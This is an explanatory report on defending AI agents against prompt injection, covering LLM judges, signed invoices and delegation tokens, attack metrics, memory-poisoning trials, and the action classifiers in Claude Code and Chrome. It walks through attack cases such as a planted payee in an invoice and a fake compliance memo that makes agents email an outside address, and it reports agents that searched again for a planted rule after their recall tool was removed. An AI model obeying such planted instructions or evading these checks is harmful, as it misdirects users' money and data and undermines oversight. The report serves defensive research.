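# LLM judges and cryptographic verification as defences against injected instructions

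## Injected instructions and the two kinds of check

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, such as sending email, running code or making payments, on behalf of a user. To do this, it reads web pages, messages and documents that other people wrote, and these may contain an injected instruction, which is text that an attacker planted to change what the agent does. This attack has been called prompt injection since 2022. It is direct when the attacker types to the model, and indirect when the attacker leaves the text somewhere the agent will later look, so that an honest user sets off the attack unknowingly. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the indirect form in 2023, as *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) recounts.

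Developers use two kinds of check to stop an agent from acting on such text. An LLM judge is a separate language-model call that assesses the meaning of content or a proposed action, then approves or rejects it. Its assessment can be wrong. A cryptographic check is exact but much narrower in scope. It verifies a digital signature, a value made with a private key, to establish who approved a message and that nobody has changed it since.

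### How an injected instruction becomes a tool call

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop of six steps. The model receives a system prompt from the developer and a request from the user. It may then fetch background documents and reason about a plan. It generates a tool call, meaning the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the model's context, the text from which the model generates its next step.

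The system prompt and the user's request come from people the agent should obey, but the tool results may come from anyone. The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Gupta and Tembey (2026) note in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* that the same layers of the network process the whole sequence. Developers put markers between the parts, but the markers are also text, and the model can fail to respect them.

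Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the visitor's text as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no equivalent, because they only predict the next token from the text so far. The article concludes that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, and advises them to rely more on safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do.

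In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether injected text could redirect a payment in Banking Assistant, an open-source application to which third parties can submit invoices. The test invoice named Contoso Ltd as the vendor but also carried a note, written by an automated attack tool, that aimed to redirect the money to someone called Alice. The user asked the assistant to retrieve the invoice, identify the vendor and the total, and help pay it. When the assistant fetched the invoice, the note entered its context along with the vendor's name and the amount. In one run, the assistant then selected Alice as the payee and specified a payment method. Its system prompt required it to ask the user for confirmation before submitting a payment. It did so, and the test ended before any payment was made.

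The attack doesn't require a break-in, because the assistant has real authority over the account and the bank's software processes a payment to Alice like any other. Security engineers call a component a confused deputy when an outsider steers it into using its authority for the outsider's purpose. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) divides the attack into a source, a way to influence the system, and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here the note is the source and the payment tool is the sink. Developers can put a check at the source or the sink.

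### Where a judge can sit and what it reads

A judge at the source reads the invoice before the agent does. *MAS-Guard* (2026) includes such a judge, which looks for instructions inside tool results. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a case much like the invoice, in which a user asks an agent to pay a bill that contains text redirecting the payment. A filter called PIGuard scored each sentence of the bill and removed the planted block, and the fixed attack never succeeded.

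That attack was easy to tell apart from an invoice. Legitimate invoices contain payees, account numbers and requests for money, so a judge cannot treat such text as suspicious on its own. OpenAI reports that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, and that systems that classify incoming text do not usually catch them. Detecting a malicious input then becomes as hard as detecting a lie, and the classifier often lacks the context it needs.

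A judge at the sink compares a proposed tool call with the user's request before the call runs. *MAS-Guard* has a second judge at this point, which assesses whether the user's intent and the context support an action that would change something. The guardrail in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) operates at the same point, and can block the call and ask the user for clarification.

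The invoice is also difficult for this judge, because a call to pay Alice does not contradict the user's instruction to "pay this invoice". Finding out whom to pay was part of the task. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent: the agent has permission to act on what it finds while carrying them out. They argue that existing benchmarks largely omit these tasks, which makes defences that ignore outside content look better than they are. To object to Alice, the judge needs the information that the vendor is Contoso, which has to come from the invoice unless some other trusted record contains it.

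Developers can limit how much of the attacker's text reaches the judge. The judge in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) receives the user's request, a few fields of the call such as the tool name and file name, and flags showing whether the session has handled outside content. It never receives free text from the agent or from a document, so an attacker cannot send it a paragraph of argument. The attacker can still influence a field such as a file name or a payee's name, because the agent chooses it after reading hostile content. The paper warns against assuming that the judge reliably verifies intent when the file name may have been influenced in this way.

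A judge can also read the whole record of messages, calls and results. *guardscope* (2026) lists one such judge, ShieldAgent, which extracts rules from policy documents and evaluates sequences of actions against them. With the full record of the invoice task, a judge could see that the vendor was Contoso and that Alice appeared only in the note. But it would also read the note. The judge is a language model that takes in everything as one sequence, so an attacker can aim an injected instruction at the judge as easily as at the agent.

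*ScopeJudge* (2026) uses the term "transcript strategy" for the function that selects which part of the record reaches the judge, and treats the selection as a design choice. The judge then outputs 0 to let the call run or 1 to reject it. After a rejection, the surrounding software either requests a different action from the agent or refers the matter to a person. All of this has to happen before the call runs, because a judge that reads the record afterwards can report a payment to Alice but cannot stop it.

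### What a signature proves and what it leaves open

A signature check does not depend on what the message means. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal standard, each signer has a secret private key and a matching public key. Software condenses the message into a short digest and uses the private key to turn the digest into a signature. Anyone with the public key can then verify that the holder of the private key signed the message (its origin) and that it has not changed since (its integrity).

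Suppose Contoso signs its invoices. If an attacker intercepts one and changes the vendor's name to Alice, the signature becomes invalid and the paying software can reject the invoice. But if an injected instruction was already in the invoice when Contoso signed it, perhaps because someone had tampered with Contoso's billing system, the signature is still valid. An attacker can also sign an invoice with their own key. That signature is valid too, and the payer's software can use it to detect the forgery only if it has a record of which key belongs to Contoso.

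Freshness needs something extra. A copy of a signed invoice is as valid as the original, so a signature alone does not prevent a second payment. Writing a date into the message does not settle the matter, because the date is only the signer's claim. NIST (2009) advised using a timestamp from a trusted authority, or including data that the verifier had supplied. In April 2025 NIST proposed to withdraw that guidance on the grounds that other standards bodies had published better material on timestamps, which leaves the basic point standing. One common method is a nonce, a value that the verifier accepts only once. In tests that Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, reports, software rejected a used token on all 452 occasions when it came back a second time. (Leong's tokens use a shared secret key in place of a public and private pair, so anyone able to check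 a token could also make one.)

Signing the invoice constrains the supplier, but the user can also constrain the agent by signing a delegation token, a record of which agent may do what, for whom and until when. The actions the token permits are its scope. A reference monitor, which is ordinary software outside the model, checks every action against the token before the action can run. AP2's *Agent Authorization*, part of a protocol for payments by agents, takes a similar approach. The user approves the content of a "mandate" on a trusted surface and delegates it to the agent, so whoever verifies the action at the end knows what the user approved.

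If the token names Contoso as the only payee, the monitor blocks a payment to Alice even if the note has completely misled the model. This is the main argument for signatures. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (2026) makes the general point that an injection may take over the model's reasoning but cannot create permission to act outside a schedule that someone signed in advance.

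The argument depends on how narrow the token's scope is. A token that permits "this month's bills, up to $5,000" also permits a payment of $900 to Alice. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) similarly notes that signing a robot's mission does not prove that the mission is safe or correctly written, and does not prevent misuse when the signed policy is too broad. The source of the name in the token also matters. If the agent read the invoice before filling in the token for the user to approve, Alice's name may have come from the note, and a user in a hurry may sign it. Leong describes the limit as the difference between establishing who signed a record and establishing whether its content carries authority. Confused deputies exposed this difference in Leong's experiments.

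### Measuring whether a check helps

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *GreyZone*, four automated attack tools succeeded in 21.0% to 25.4% of runs. The agents and tasks differed between the two studies, some of the *GreyZone* attacks were direct, and most of the competition's scenarios also required the agent to hide the harmful action from the user, so the higher rates in *GreyZone* do not show that software attacks better than people do.

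The attack success rate also depends on how success is defined. Zhou and colleagues required a completed transaction, so they recorded a failed attack for the run in which the assistant chose Alice and asked for confirmation. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) counts a case as successful if any of several attempts works, and reports first-attempt success separately.

The attack success rate with a check in place has to be compared with the undefended baseline, which is the rate for the same agent on the same attacks without the check. A rate of 2% with the check means little if the baseline was also 2%. The check's false negative rate is the share of attacks it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of legitimate content or actions it blocks. False positives matter a lot when attacks are rare. If 5 invoices in 1,000 contain a planted payee, a judge with a false positive rate of 2% blocks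 about 20 legitimate invoices to catch at most 5 bad ones.

Utility measures that loss as the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes with the check in place. *PIArena* (2026) shows why the attack success rate is not enough on its own. A detector called Attention Tracker reduced attack success to 0%, but also reduced utility to 0% on most of the datasets. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes also measuring utility against an undefended baseline and recording how often a defence asks the user for approval.

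A calculation with invented numbers shows how these measures combine. Suppose an agent obeys 30% of the injected instructions it reads, and a judge misses 10% of ordinary injections. The judge also misses 80% of injections from a judge-aware attacker, who knows that a judge is present and writes text meant to both pass the judge and steer the agent.

| Situation | Agent obeys | Judge misses | Attack succeeds |
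|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 30% | – | 30% |
| Judge, ordinary injections | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Judge, judge-aware attacker | 30% | 80% | 24% |

The same judge prevents nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed in one case, and one in five in the other. Even in the better case, where 3% of attempts succeed, an attacker who submits 20 invoices has about a 46% chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts are independent.

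Multiplying the two percentages assumes that the judge's misses are unrelated to the agent's obedience. If the injections that the judge misses and those that the agent obeys overlap as much as possible, the 3% becomes 10% and the 24% becomes 30%, the same as with no judge. If they overlap as little as possible, the figures fall to 0% and 10%. The table also keeps obedience at 30%, although text that has to satisfy a judge may steer the agent less well. For a judge that reads proposed actions, evaluators can avoid the independence assumption by measuring its misses only on calls that an injection produced.

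There is some evidence that the assumption fails in practice. Gupta and Tembey tested five detectors that do a similar job to LLM judges but work by reading a model's internal state. They scored each by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless input, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the detector PIShield reached 0.898 on attacks that the model had ignored but only 0.637 on attacks that had worked. An overall miss rate would make such a detector look more protective than it is. Another detector, Attention Tracker, did better on the successful attacks, reaching 0.949. Its poor results in *PIArena* do not contradict this, because a detector can rank inputs well and still block nearly everything if its threshold is too low.

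### What the attacker may know

An attacker who doesn't know the check exists writes instructions as if the agent were unprotected. Static tests, which use a fixed set of attacks not adapted to the defence, mostly measure this case. An attacker who knows only that a check exists can try to write instructions that evade it.

The protocol in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* assumes that the attacker also knows the rules, such as the judge's instructions or the monitor's policy. An attacker who has read a judge's instructions knows what the judge looks for, but knowing the rules of a signature scheme doesn't help in forging a signature, because the method is public anyway and only the private key is secret. The attacker can, however, learn from a token's scope which actions are still allowed.

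An attacker who can also see verdicts can submit something, learn whether it passed, and revise it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its attacks for hundreds of rounds based on the defended system's responses. An evaluation that revises its attacks this way is an adaptive test, and Dziemian and colleagues note that such attacks have broken defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%.

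Published tests do not always fit a single level. Gupta and Tembey strengthened some attacks based on the target model's behaviour, but the attacker never received the detectors' scores, so the attacks adapted to the agent and not to the check. Competitors in Dziemian and colleagues' study saw the whole preceding conversation and the exact action they had to cause, which is more than most real attackers would have. In the invoice test, the attack tool received only an acknowledgment that its invoice had arrived. The tool's stated objective mentioned that the assistant would ask the user for confirmation, but the note it generated did not account for this.

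## A judge that screens retrieved documents

An injected instruction can take effect after the conversation in which the agent reads it has ended. Many agents have a memory that keeps facts between conversations, and an agent that saves a planted rule there may follow it later. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tested six defences against this delayed attack, including an LLM judge that screened each document before the agent saw it. In October 2026 Leong corrected the paper after finding a software bug that had distorted part of the results.

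### The four-session trial

The attacker in these trials could add documents to a collection that the agent searched, but could not change the agent's prompts, tools or memory, and did not see the runs. One planted document looked like an internal compliance memo and required the agent to forward outgoing email to an outside address. A second, much shorter document gave the same address. The only other document in the collection contained sensitive project information.

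Each attack run had four sessions. In the first, the user asked the agent to look up compliance rules and save any it found. The second and third contained ordinary calendar and search tasks. In the fourth, the user asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a project status email. The software erased the conversation history between sessions but kept the memory and the document collection. An attack succeeded if the agent sent an email to the attacker's address in any session, or sent the sensitive material to another unauthorised recipient. Drafting an email did not count, although the drafting tool's reply prompted the agent to send what it had written.

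Leong used nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, and ran each one 40 times with each defence and 40 times with none, for 2,520 attack runs. Another 2,520 runs were controls, in which the agent only had to write the email and the collection held no planted documents.

The design favoured the attacker. Leong chose models that had obeyed the planted rule in a screening test, and nearly all searches returned the whole collection. The user had also asked the agent to save compliance rules, so saving this one was part of the task. These choices suit a comparison of defences, because each defence faces an attack that would otherwise work, but the success rates do not measure how often such attacks work in practice. The models ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their output. Almost every set of 40 runs produced either 0 or 40 successes, so Leong cautions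 that the trials are closer to nine independent observations than to thousands.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success, nine models | Attack success, seven models with reproducible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| Minimiser | Removes irrelevant parts of the user's request | 88.9% | 100% |
| Sanitiser | Looks for injections in the user's request | 88.9% | 100% |
| Retrieval sanitiser | Looks for injections in retrieved documents | 88.9% | 100% |
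| Retrieval judge | Asks a small language model whether each retrieved document is malicious | 88.9% | 100% |
| Prompt Hardening | Adds four security rules to the agent's system prompt | 77.8% | 100% |
| Memory Sandbox | Removes the tool that recalls stored facts | 11.1% | 0% |

The 88.9% figure represents eight of the nine models. The ninth, QwQ-32B, sent the email only when Leong removed its recall tool. The undefended figure is slightly lower because one run timed out.

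The two filters on the user's request could not have worked, because the request was harmless. The retrieval sanitiser scanned the memo but removed nothing, and its classifier was trained on only 48 examples. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a broader study of attacks on agent memory, also reports that existing injection defences do not fully cover these attacks.

### Weak and strong judges on the same memo

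The judge in the main trial was a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. It approved the memo in all 360 runs. It gave reasons for approving harmless documents but left the reason blank for the memo.

Leong then tried the 7-billion-parameter version with two of the agents. In 80 runs, it judged the memo 120 times and never flagged it, so attack success stayed at 100%. It also flagged none of the other documents in 400 decisions. Its false positive rate was therefore zero, which is misleading without its miss rate of 100%.

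Three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did much better. Each judged the memo 50 times, along with 50 draws from a set of ten harmless compliance documents. All three flagged the memo every time and never flagged a harmless document.

This was a classification test with no agent attached, so it does not show that these judges would have stopped the attack. The judges never judged the second planted document, which would still have given an agent the attacker's address. Fifty readings of one memo test only one attack. Even if the ten harmless documents were a fair sample, a judge with no false alarms on them could still have a false positive rate of up to about 28%, at the 95% confidence level.

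Some of the gap between the frontier judges and the small judges could come from differences other than size. The frontier judges also had a different prompt, output format and software to read their answers, and the small judges approved a document whenever an error occurred.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) provides other evidence that a 7-billion-parameter judge can detect injections. Liu gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the user's request and one tool result, and asked whether the result tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. With the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, the judge caught 57.4% of injections in AgentDojo, a widely used agent benchmark. Liu's attacks were fixed, and many were blunt commands to the model, which are easier to recognise than a compliance memo. The same question might also have worked badly in Leong's trial, where the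 user had asked the agent to save rules.

The question matters for strong models too. As a judge, GPT-5.1 flagged the memo in every trial, but when Leong ran it as the agent, it saved the rule and emailed the attacker in 10 out of 10 runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 5 out of 10. So a separate call with a single question can catch text that the same model would act on during a task. This is some of the better evidence for judges, though again it covers only one memo.

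Contract review offers a cleaner comparison of weak and strong judges. One party to a contract may plant an instruction in the text for the other party's AI reviewer. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a mid-tier model, and Claude Opus 4.8, a frontier model at the time, with the same detection prompt. Both separated altered contracts from their originals almost perfectly, and they differed mainly in false alarms. Haiku flagged 1.67% of 683 clean commercial contracts and 5% of 510 public ones, while Opus flagged none. Haiku also flagged a harmless instruction to AI reviewers about 80% of the time.

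Heimann and colleagues then had Opus recheck only the contracts that Haiku had flagged. This removed the false alarms, still caught 90% of the planted instructions that directed the review, and cost 6.5 times less than using Opus for everything. This approach depends on the cheaper judge flagging too much. In Leong's trial the small judges flagged nothing, so a stronger model would have had nothing to recheck.

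A newer or stronger model is not always the better choice. In *Send a SCOUT First* (2026), GPT-5.2 caught more attacks than GPT-4o but had a much higher false positive rate, and GPT-4o remained the best balanced judge. The benefit of a better prompt may also depend on the model's size. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports that extra guidance in the prompt helped most models with at least 14 billion parameters, but most smaller ones could not use it. Those judges had a different task, grading other models' answers, but the result suggests that a better prompt might not have fixed the 1.5-billion-parameter judge.

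### When the judge gives no answer

The call to a judge can time out, fail or return something unreadable. A judge that fails open then lets the document through, while one that fails closed blocks it. Leong's small judges failed open. Leong does not think this alone explains the blank reasons, but failing open makes a broken judge hard to tell from one that approved the document, unless the software logs errors separately.

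Products differ on whether to block a request when the check itself fails. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that stops developers from sending confidential data to coding agents. The filter blocks on any error, including a model response that takes longer than ten seconds, on the grounds that a leak is irreversible and a false alarm only inconveniences the developer. The security guardrail in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience V1 API* also blocks by default, but has a setting that bypasses the check when its model fails. TrueFoundry, a company that sells software for managing AI systems, offers both options. Its documentation recommends a trial period followed by the setting that lets requests through when the guardrail fails, so that an outage at the guardrail's provider does not take down the customer's application.

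Suppose the judge fails on 2% of calls, and otherwise misses 10% of attacks and blocks 2% of legitimate documents. If the system accepts documents when the judge fails (failing open), it misses 11.8% of attacks and blocks just under 2% of legitimate documents. If it rejects them (failing closed), it misses 9.8% of attacks and blocks about 4% of legitimate documents. These figures hold if failures are equally common on both kinds of document. If attackers' documents cause more failures, a system that fails open will miss more than 11.8% of attacks.

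### When to credit a defence

Leong registered 115 statistical comparisons before collecting data, then excluded seven that involved QwQ-32B because attacks on it succeeded 0% of the time without a defence. In those runs the model drafted an email to the attacker but did not send it, so even a judge that approved everything would have appeared to protect it perfectly. Leong excluded the comparisons after seeing the baseline, which is normally a reason for suspicion, but reports 12 significant results with them included and 10 without them.

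An attack success rate of zero can also result from how the test was set up. An early screen of 21 frontier models found no successful attacks in 210 runs because the collection did not contain the planted documents. Later, with the documents in place, the attack never succeeded against GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol or Claude Haiku 4.5 in 40 runs each, but these models had sent almost no email to anyone. When Leong supplied the email's content and asked for it to be sent, the attack succeeded in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs respectively.

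The software bug also produced false zeros. It discarded the planted rule when some agents tried to save it, so GPT-5.1 followed the rule in 0 of 10 runs with the bug and 10 of 10 without it. An earlier version of the paper compared Memory Sandbox with one of these faulty baselines and concluded that Memory Sandbox made attacks more successful. Leong has withdrawn that conclusion.

Leong credits a defence only if two conditions hold. First, the undefended agent must be vulnerable again when someone restarts the software and repeats the test. Second, the defended and undefended runs must show no systematic difference before the defence acts.

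Prompt Hardening fails the first condition. All of its improvement came from Qwen-3.5-122B, which went from 100% to 0%. But when Leong repeated the undefended test on a freshly started machine, that model did not follow the planted rule in any of five runs, so the security rules may not have caused the drop. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a separate study of delayed attacks, also reports that prompt-based defences work inconsistently across models.

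The second condition revealed a subtler problem in Leong's test of a filter that strips unapproved addresses from a stored fact when the agent recalls it. One version of GLM-4.7-Flash went from 100% to 0% with this filter. But in the first session, before recalling anything, the agent saved four facts in the undefended runs and only one in the filtered runs, so something other than the filter had already changed its behaviour. Leong credits the filter only for three Qwen models that met both conditions.

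The frontier judges cannot be credited under this rule either, because nobody ran an agent with and without them. The second condition is easiest to check when runs are nearly identical, as they were at temperature 0. Hosted models vary more from run to run, so evaluators would need enough runs to tell a systematic difference from chance.

### Removing the recall tool instead

Memory Sandbox lets the agent save facts and list their names but gives it no tool for reading them back. This defence does not depend on recognising the memo, so it makes no difference how convincing the memo looks. Attack success fell to 0% for eight of the nine models.

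Removing the recall tool failed as a defence when an agent found the rule somewhere else. The memo was still in the document collection, and some agents searched for it again when the tool was missing. QwQ-32B did this, and the attack's success rate rose from 0% to 100%, although that result did not reproduce. Leong saw the same behaviour in models run on Amazon's Bedrock service. Without the recall tool, the attack succeeded in 39 of 40 runs for Mistral Large 3, 22 of 40 for gpt-oss-120b and 13 of 40 for GLM-5. Most of the successful attacks on gpt-oss-120b came in the third session, before the user had asked for the email.

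Leong traced the attack's route in a further experiment with GPT-5.1. When Leong removed the recall tool in the last session, the attack succeeded in 74 of 99 runs, and the agent had searched the collection in all 74. When Leong also removed the search tool, the attack failed in all 285 runs. It also failed in all 210 runs where the recall tool remained but always reported finding nothing, so the agent looked elsewhere only when the recall tool was missing. These runs predate the bug fix, so although they identify the route, they are a poor guide to how much protection the sandbox gives.

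The sandbox also disrupts legitimate work, an effect the trials barely measured. The control task did not require memory, so every model could still attempt it. Under attack, Qwen-2.5-72B stopped before writing the email in all 40 runs, because another tool's output contained an instruction to use the missing tool. The disruption would be much greater for an agent that needs its memory for legitimate work.

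A judge on retrieved documents leaves the memory usable, and it would screen the memo again each time an agent searched for it. A strong judge could therefore cover the gap in the sandbox, and the sandbox would limit the damage from a document the judge missed. Leong tested the defences only one at a time.

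## Judges in shipped products: Claude Code and Chrome

Unlike Leong's trials, shipped products combine several checks, and the newest models in them already resist most injections. Anthropic and Google have both described a judge that reads a proposed action before it runs. Anthropic uses its judge in Claude Code, a coding agent that runs commands on a developer's machine, and Google uses one in the agent built into the Chrome browser.

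### Which actions Claude Code sends to its judge

Claude Code used to ask the user before running most commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and people who approve that many tend to stop reading them. Some developers turned the requests off. Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, dates from 24 March 2026, according to Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, approves or blocks actions in the user's place. It is now the default for new terminal sessions on every plan.

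Many actions never reach the classifier. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code first applies any rules that the user or an administrator has written to allow, deny or ask about particular actions. It then approves most file reads and most edits inside the project folder, which developers can review through version control. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the launch of a subagent (another agent that takes on part of the task).

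Auto mode suspends the user's broadest rules, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most damaging commands skip the classifier. Narrower rules stay in force, so the classifier doesn't judge a particular test command the user has allowed, unless the user changes a setting that sends nearly all shell commands for review.

### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from lookups such as file searches) and the project's standing instructions to the agent. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls. If the agent reads a web page with a planted instruction and then tries to upload a password file, the classifier receives the upload command but not the page. These inputs are documented for requests that Claude Code itself sends, but in many sessions Anthropic's servers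 now carry out the review instead.

Anthropic removes tool results from the classifier's input because hostile text enters through them, and removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to accept a bad action. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. With only the tool calls as input, it had the fewest misses but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

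The drawback is that the classifier can't trace a value to its source. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that ID in a query or made it up. The invoice from the first section would pose the same problem, because the user named no payee.

Claude Code's own software gives the classifier a few facts to narrow this gap. Before a command that would discard unsaved work, it checks whether there is any. It also checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted.

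The classifier's instructions contain a list of actions to block, exceptions, and guidance on what counts as the user's consent. Anthropic divides the blocking rules into soft and hard. A soft rule does not apply if the user has specifically described the action, so "force-push this branch" permits overwriting that branch's history, but "clean up the repo" does not. A hard rule applies whatever the user has said. The built-in hard rule blocks sending private data to outsiders.

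The review has two stages. In the first, the classifier outputs a single yes-or-no token for whether to block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the result is to block, the classifier processes the same material again and reasons through the decision before giving a final answer. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning runs only on the few that don't.

A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if something looks like an injection, but the agent still receives the text. Anthropic argues that the two layers compound, because an attacker has to get past the probe, steer the agent and produce an action that the classifier accepts. That is plausible, but it doesn't mean their miss rates can be multiplied, and Anthropic's engineering account doesn't include an error rate for the probe.

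Subagents need extra checks because the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message inside them, so a task the user never wanted would look fully authorised. The classifier reviews each task before the main agent delegates it, when it can still compare the task with the user's message. It reviews the subagent's work again at the end, in case an injection influenced the subagent while it was working, but this second review only adds a warning to the report.

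### What happens after a block

The session normally continues after a block. The agent receives the refusal as a tool result, with an instruction to find a safer route and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

In an unattended run there may be nobody to ask. Anthropic's engineering account describes stopping the process at that point, but in the current documentation the agent skips the blocked action and keeps working. The limit on repeated attempts is therefore a weaker safeguard in unattended runs than it was in the original design.

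Claude Code blocks the action if the classifier returns no usable answer, so the check fails closed. The documentation treats these cases separately from real refusals.

### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic's engineering account reports error rates on three sets of actions: ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff, real cases in which the agent overreached, and generated attempts to send private data out.

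| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 generated data leaks | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets through more dangerous actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for similar actions could be between roughly 9% and 30%.

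False alarms accumulate over a long session. At a rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 100 harmless reviewed actions has about a one in three chance of at least one wrongful block, if the errors are independent. The agent usually tries another way after a block, so false alarms are less disruptive than they would be if each one ended the task.

These error rates cover dangerous actions in general. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for agents that overreach or make honest mistakes, and none of the three sets consists of actions that an injection caused. The data leaks come closest, since stealing data is a common aim of injections.

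Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with the human reviewers it replaces. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding sessions that each included one approval request for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 89% of them. Testers also became less careful, rejecting about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own code, though, and developers with something to lose might have read the requests more closely.

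Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of its successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier. Apollo then retested it on attacks Anthropic hadn't seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement therefore extended beyond the examples Apollo had shared, but the test didn't measure how well the new version would hold up if Apollo revised its attacks against it.

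### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's judge, the User Alignment Critic. A planning model reads web pages and proposes the next step, such as adding a T-shirt to a shopping cart. The critic, a separate model built with Gemini, then checks every proposed step against the user's stated goal. Claude Code, by contrast, lets routine actions through without sending them to a judge.

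The Critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, not unfiltered web content. This approach draws partly on research designs that restrict a judge's input. Parker doesn't list what the metadata contains and claims only that web content can't poison the Critic directly. A page might still influence the Critic through values that the planner chose after reading it.

When the Critic rejects a step, it sends feedback to the planner, which makes a new plan. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user.

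A variant of the Critic also decides whether a new website is relevant to the task before the agent opens it. Other limits don't depend on a model's judgement. Chrome only allows the model to write web addresses that are known and public, because an address can carry private data to an attacker. It asks the user before the agent opens a banking or medical site on a fixed list, or signs in with a saved password. The agent is also supposed to pause before a purchase or payment. For an invoice with a planted payee, that pause may matter more than the Critic, because the user might know that the bill came from Contoso.

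Chrome also scans each page for injections while the planner works. If the scan flags a page, Chrome can block actions based on that page's content, which is a stronger response than Claude Code's warning.

Parker gives no false positive or false negative rate for the Critic. Google's automated tests produce attack success rates, which its engineers use to check how a change affects the agent's safety, but the post doesn't include them. In a later page on Chrome's auto browse feature, Google Cloud describes the same design and asserts that the Critic vetoes an action instantly if an injection tries to hijack the agent. The page gives no miss rate, so readers can't tell how well the Critic works.

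### What safeguards add when the model already resists

The figures below compare the same models with and without safeguards. All of them come from Anthropic or from tests it commissioned.

| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Adaptive attacks | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, web browser | 100 per environment | Yes | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 | Yes | 78.6% | 57.1% |
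| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 10 per scenario | No | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 10 per scenario | No | 0.09% on average | 0% |

The two rows use different measures. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports the share of individual attacks that worked. The Opus 4.6 figures, which VentureBeat took from the model's February 2026 system card, show how often an attacker succeeded at least once within 200 attempts. Without safeguards, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 worked 17.8% of the time. The two rows therefore don't show that Opus 4.6 was ten times easier to attack.

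Safeguards in shipped products also differ in how much they help. With Opus 4.5, the earlier safeguards in Anthropic's browser extension lowered the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved version lowered it to 1.4% against the same kind of attacker. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 13.8% without safeguards, 10.8% with the old ones and 1.9% with the new ones.

For Opus 4.6, safeguards stopped roughly a quarter of the successes an attacker would otherwise have had by the 200th attempt, but the attacker was still more likely than not to get through. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards, so a check could not have improved the result.

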